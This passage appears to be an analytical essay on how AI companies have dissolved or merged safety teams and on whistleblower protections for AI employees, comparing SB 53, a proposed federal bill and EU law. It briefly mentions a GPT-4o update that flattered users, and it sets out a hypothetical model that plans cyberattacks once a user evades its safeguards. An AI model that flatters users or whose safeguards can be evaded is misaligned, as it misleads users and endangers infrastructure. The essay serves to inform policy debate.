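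Three reasons support the critics. A researcher who reports to the head of a product has to bring bad news to the person who gains most from launching it, so a separate team offers some independence. A separate team also has a leader who can object on its behalf and, if that fails, resign in public, as Leike did. Finally, outsiders can more easily check whether a separate team gets the resources it was promised. OpenAI had pledged computing power to Superalignment specifically, so reporters could ask whether the team was getting it. They could hardly have checked a promise to devote the same amount to safety across the whole company.

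Within days of the closure, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued for merging in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*. He wrote that a separate safety team easily becomes an internal police force, so engineers and managers see it as an opponent and discount even its sound warnings. A separate team may also become preoccupied with compliance and miss the larger danger, as he thinks happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He quoted the industrial safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote that safety bureaucracies tend to turn safety from "an ethical responsibility for operational people" into a matter of answering to people who do not do the work. Ball added that safety and capability are hard to separate in AI. For example, training models on human ratings began as a safety technique, but it also made ChatGPT useful.

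OpenAI's history supports part of this. If its researchers had been in closer contact with the people launching the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the release process might have included a test for sycophancy.

Ball is less convincing when he argues that managers ignored safety teams before the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters partly because they saw safety as a separate box to tick. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who warned repeatedly against launching Challenger in the cold but could not overcome the pressure on NASA and its contractor. The presidential commission on that accident also criticised NASA for cutting its safety staff and for placing some safety offices under the managers whose work they were meant to check, which is an argument for making safety teams more independent.

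Superalignment also wasn't the kind of team Ball's argument is mainly about. He conceded that it did core research, and a reader of the essay replied that it was a research project, less like an internal watchdog than like Anthropic's separate interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. The case for merging is strong for testing a product that is about to launch, because the people who build it can fix what they find, but much weaker for research on future systems, because no product team has a deadline that depends on it.

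But having a separate team does not guarantee independence either. Google pushed out a leader of its separate Ethical AI team in a dispute over a paper, and OpenAI's leaders refused chips to Superalignment, which was also a separate team. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only "the appearance of scrutiny." They report that the most reliable organisations spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. Ball also thinks some central oversight is essential, so their positions are closer than they first appear. Both would object to the situation a former OpenAI employee described to the newsletter Obsolete in 2025, in which the employee "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

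### Five tests of whether the work survived

A company can truthfully say that a team's work continues when only a fraction of it does. Five things would show how much survived a merger: staff numbers, budget or computing power, the reporting line, the power to delay a launch, and freedom to publish.

Staff numbers are the easiest to find, but even they can mislead. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Meta, formerly Facebook, had more than 300 people working on elections in 2020 and about 60 in 2022. These figures may not count the same kind of staff. The article described the 300 as people from product and engineering teams across the company, and the 60 as people who worked mainly on elections, excluding hundreds of others who spent part of their time on election work. Elsewhere it treated both figures as counts of people who worked only on elections, which would make the comparison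 fair. The 300 were also not necessarily the roughly 300 members of Civic Integrity.

Meta disputed the fall from 300 to 60 but would not say how many people worked on elections full time, according to WHYY's *Meta mum on election misinformation efforts as midterms loom*. Meta said it would draw on hundreds of employees from 40 other teams. In 2018 it had told reporters how many people worked in its election war room. It issued more than 30 detailed statements on protecting US elections between 2018 and 2020, but only a one-page document for the 2022 midterms. The number of specialists probably did fall, though perhaps not by four-fifths.

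| Test | Civic Integrity | Google's Ethical AI team | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Probably fell; the size of the fall is disputed | Unknown for the original team; Google planned to double the wider group | Unknown for the team; about 30 to about 16 across the company, by Kokotajlo's estimate |
| Budget or computing power | Unknown | Unknown | Far below the pledge before the merger; unknown after it |
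| Reporting line | Moved under Rosen; by 2022 election staff no longer met Zuckerberg weekly | Moved under Croak, then into Google DeepMind | Spread across research teams |
| Power to delay a launch | Unknown; a former member said the surviving teams had less power to make changes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freedom to publish | Unknown | Apparently fell in 2020; unknown since | Unknown for the team; Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at the company |

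The power to delay a launch matters most, because without it even a large, well-funded team can only give advice. It is also the test with the least evidence. At OpenAI, the safety and security committee holds some of that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, do not record him naming the models or saying how long the delays were.

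Limits on publishing are also hard to judge, because some are legitimate. Brundage had helped write OpenAI's rules and thought it reasonable for a company to have them, but he left partly because the constraints had "become too much" for him. Kokotajlo blamed the limits on the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. These accounts concern different people and kinds of research, but they make it more likely that former Superalignment staff faced such limits too.

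### Safety teams that have lasted

Commentators list examples of safety teams that ended, so their lists cannot show how often safety teams end. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported in 2024 that it had grown by more than a third in the previous year and by about as much so far that year. Anthropic's interpretability team is still a separate group. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. He also testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. His figure includes people who write rules for models and investigate misuse, so it does not contradict Kokotajlo's much smaller figure.

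A fairer method is to choose the teams before knowing what became of them. OpenAI set up three safety teams in 2023. It closed Superalignment within a year, Safety Systems still exists, and the status of Preparedness is disputed. Three teams are too few to estimate how often AI companies close safety teams, and that rate would also need to be compared with how often they close other teams. Engadget noted around the time of the Preparedness dispute that OpenAI had recently shut down its video app, Sora.

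The lists may also miss teams that have declined gradually. A dissolution or a firing makes news, but a team that loses its people one at a time may keep its name for years, and outsiders will count it as having survived. Safety Systems still exists, but Jain is at least its third head since 2023.

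## Whistleblower protection and the Right to Warn letter

Much of what outsiders know about the decline of safety teams comes from people who left or leaked. US law protected Frances Haugen better than it protects most of them. She filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Next Question's *Frances Haugen* recounts, alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. Misleading investors is illegal, and after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress protected employees who report it. In the conversation with Jeff Horwitz that Hendrix published, Haugen said the laws those companies' whistleblowers had won applied to her.

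An employee at an AI company may have nothing illegal to report, because the company can find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway without clearly breaking any US law.

### Which protections reach a private company

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly covers listed companies and their contractors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also reaches private companies, because they too sell shares to investors, but it protects only people who report a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. California's general whistleblower statute covers private employers but requires a suspected violation of law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), states mostly protect only reports of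 lawbreaking, with New York the exception.

Some AI staff now work for publicly traded companies, as Haugen did. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI was still preparing to list when Axios reported on its executive departures this year, and it does not appear to have listed since. An Anthropic employee who believes the company has lied to shareholders about its safety tests can now use Sarbanes-Oxley. But the law helps only where there is deception, and a company that openly warns investors that its models could cause a catastrophe has not deceived them about that risk.

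### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so only someone who had refused to sign could safely talk about it.

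Daniel Kokotajlo had refused the terms, risking equity that Sayidali and her co-authors put at nearly $2 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have barred even criticism based on public facts, which makes them hard to defend as a way of protecting secrets. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely.

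OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. That July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They argued that the agreements broke an SEC rule that forbids companies, listed or not, to stop people from contacting the commission. The rule would not help someone who wanted to warn a different agency about a dangerous model. Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's promise bound only OpenAI, so another AI company could still offer its staff the same contract.

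### What the letter asked for

The Right to Warn letter followed on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding equity.
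2. To set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth commitment is the most demanding, because a company that accepts it would have to tolerate a leak. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous hotline but did not accept the four commitments.

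Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had previously advised Haugen, was representing the group behind the Right to Warn letter without charge. The organisers therefore probably knew her case well, though a shared adviser does not make the two cases alike.

Haugen had brought out thousands of pages, whereas Casey Newton complained in his column that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter offered few specifics about what they had seen. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns." This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted documents, and the signatories were asking for the freedom to be specific, but it left readers with little to check. Kokotajlo did give Roose one concrete claim, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety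 board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it, which it could not have done with a general warning about recklessness.

### What a worker must believe to be protected

Since the letter, California has passed a law, Congress has considered a bill and EU protection has begun to cover AI. All three protect a worker whose belief turns out to be wrong, as long as it was reasonable, but they differ in what the belief must be about.

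California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report that they believe their company's activities pose a danger from a "catastrophic" risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects employees who report that the company has broken the law, for instance by making false statements about catastrophic risk. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks.

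The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would require only that a report concern a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

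A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* says this protection begins for AI whistleblowers in 2026, and the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August. A worker must still believe that a breach has occurred. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach.

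Bullock and Arnold illustrate the differences with a hypothetical case. A routine test shows that a new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks once a user gets round its safeguards. These attacks could do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that staff think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports the results in confidence to a government agency.

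| Law | What the employee must reasonably believe | Who may receive the report | Is this employee protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | There is a danger from a catastrophic risk, or the company has broken SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Uncertain |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | There is a substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law | Government officials, people inside the company | Very probably |
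| EU directive with the AI Act | The company has breached EU law | People inside the company, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Probably, if employed in the EU |

Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the employee would have to argue that crippled infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even then, the statute counts cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person would be directing the model. The company's public misstatement may give the employee a better claim, but only if it concerned catastrophic risk or the company's published safety rules. SB 53 would not cover an engineer who came across the results by chance, though California's general whistleblower statute would.

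The proposed federal act fits the case much better because the employee would not need to estimate casualties or identify a legal violation. EU law might work nearly as well for someone in Paris or Dublin, but a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it.

Congress has not yet passed the federal protections. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections that also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government, has since described the bill as almost done, but lawmakers were still negotiating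 in early December. It is not clear whether they have kept the amendment.

### Trade secrets and internal channels

The main objection to such laws is that they could protect theft. An employee with a grudge might take valuable research to a competitor and call it a safety warning. This worry is more serious at an AI company than it was at Facebook, because a trained model's files can be worth billions of dollars and a rival could use them immediately.

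Grassley's bill addresses the objection by limiting who may receive a warning about danger. Bullock and Arnold think this is sensible, but acknowledge that the bill would therefore not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, or most reports of speculative future harms. If an AI employee did what Haugen did, the bill would protect their disclosures to Congress and the SEC but not to the Wall Street Journal. It also would not meet the letter's request that employees be free to go public when other channels fail. The EU directive does protect public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

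The bill would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable. This matters even if a court would have refused to enforce the contract, because the threat of a lawsuit is enough to silence many people.

Companies can offer some protection themselves. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and SB 53 now requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that strong channels could act as a pressure valve for AI companies, but staff need to know the channels exist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group Karl Koch founded to support insiders, surveyed employees of leading AI companies and found that most did not know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy.

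Internal channels work best when executives are unaware of a problem. Facebook's executives had commissioned much of the research that Haugen disclosed and had heard Civic Integrity's criticisms many times, so another channel to the same executives would probably have changed little.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she was fired for "sexual discrimination against a male employee." She denies discriminating against anyone.

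The timing fits her account, but it would look the same if a colleague had happened to complain about her that month. Both accounts could be partly true, if OpenAI received a real complaint and treated it more harshly because she had become a nuisance. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, whether the people who judged the complaint knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about other executives. OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence and has good reasons to keep personnel files private. Google's firing of Margaret Mitchell raised the same problem, because Google also cited misconduct unrelated to her research.

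Sayidali and colleagues argue that the inability to prove why someone was fired is itself a message to everyone still at the company. That is plausible, though it would also be true if the firing were entirely justified.

A law can help by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that a protected disclosure contributed to the firing. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. SB 53 probably would not have helped the OpenAI executive, because sexual content and child safety, however serious, fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

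Retaliation can also take forms that employment law barely covers. *Facebook whistleblower* (Connor, 2026) reports that Facebook disputed Haugen's claims but never sued her. Instead, according to the case study by AIWI, Koch's group, its spokespeople questioned her credibility, saying that she had worked there for less than two years, had not attended high-level meetings and was testifying about matters outside her job. Some of this was true and relevant to how much weight her testimony deserved, so no law could sensibly forbid it.

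### Leaving or staying

Many AI employees who object to their company's conduct resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on the first and largest stage of model training. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards AI systems that improve themselves. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post received 159 million views. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

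On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The advice is easiest to defend where safety staff have little influence, since their presence may then improve the company's reputation more than its products.

Haugen described the pull to stay in her conversation with Horwitz. Her colleagues on Civic Integrity believed that people might die if certain problems went unfixed, and each of them knew that "if I leave the company there'll be one less good person working on this." She was talking about Facebook in 2020, but the same dilemma applies to a safety team at an AI company, especially one that is losing people one at a time. Haugen stayed long enough to collect her evidence, then left. If everyone who cares about safety resigns on principle, fewer people will be in a position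 to notice a danger and report it, and whistleblower laws will have fewer people to protect.

Employees can also be heard without resigning. Soon after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, which Coxon would presumably dispute. Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, so Anthropic evidently tolerates frank talk about risk in general. His post is much weaker evidence that it would tolerate an employee publishing the results of a particular test.

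### Haugen's case for helping whistleblowers

Haugen argued in October 2026 that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI, according to KUAR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026). *The Social Reckoning*, a film based on her story, was about to open. Her reasoning in other interviews supports this argument. She told Connor that anyone can scrape the paint off a coffee mug and test it for lead, whereas Meta's product is intangible and different for each user. In 2022 she predicted that opaque systems would run more and more of the economy, and that only people inside the companies would know which questions to ask.

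She also thinks most of those people will need more help than she did. She was prepared to go to prison because she believed that millions of lives depended on her disclosures, but she doubts that most whistleblowers will face stakes that high. She had parents to confide in and could take her time, but in her experience most whistleblowers suffer alone and are worn out by the time they speak publicly. Staying silent is also a burden. "It's not free to keep a secret," she told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*.

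Haugen somewhat overstates how much her case changed the law. She has said she is proud that Europe passed whistleblower laws because of what she did, but the EU adopted its directive two years before she testified. She may have helped persuade national parliaments to implement it.

The aftermath of her disclosures is a more serious problem for her argument. Cadwalladr, who admires her, writes that nobody has held Facebook to account in the five years since. Disclosures seem to achieve more when they reach an agency that can act on them. The SEC can investigate and fine the companies that whistleblowers report, and it has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since its reward programme began in 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. No US agency has comparable powers over the safety of AI models. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a breach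 of SB 53, but that is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading.
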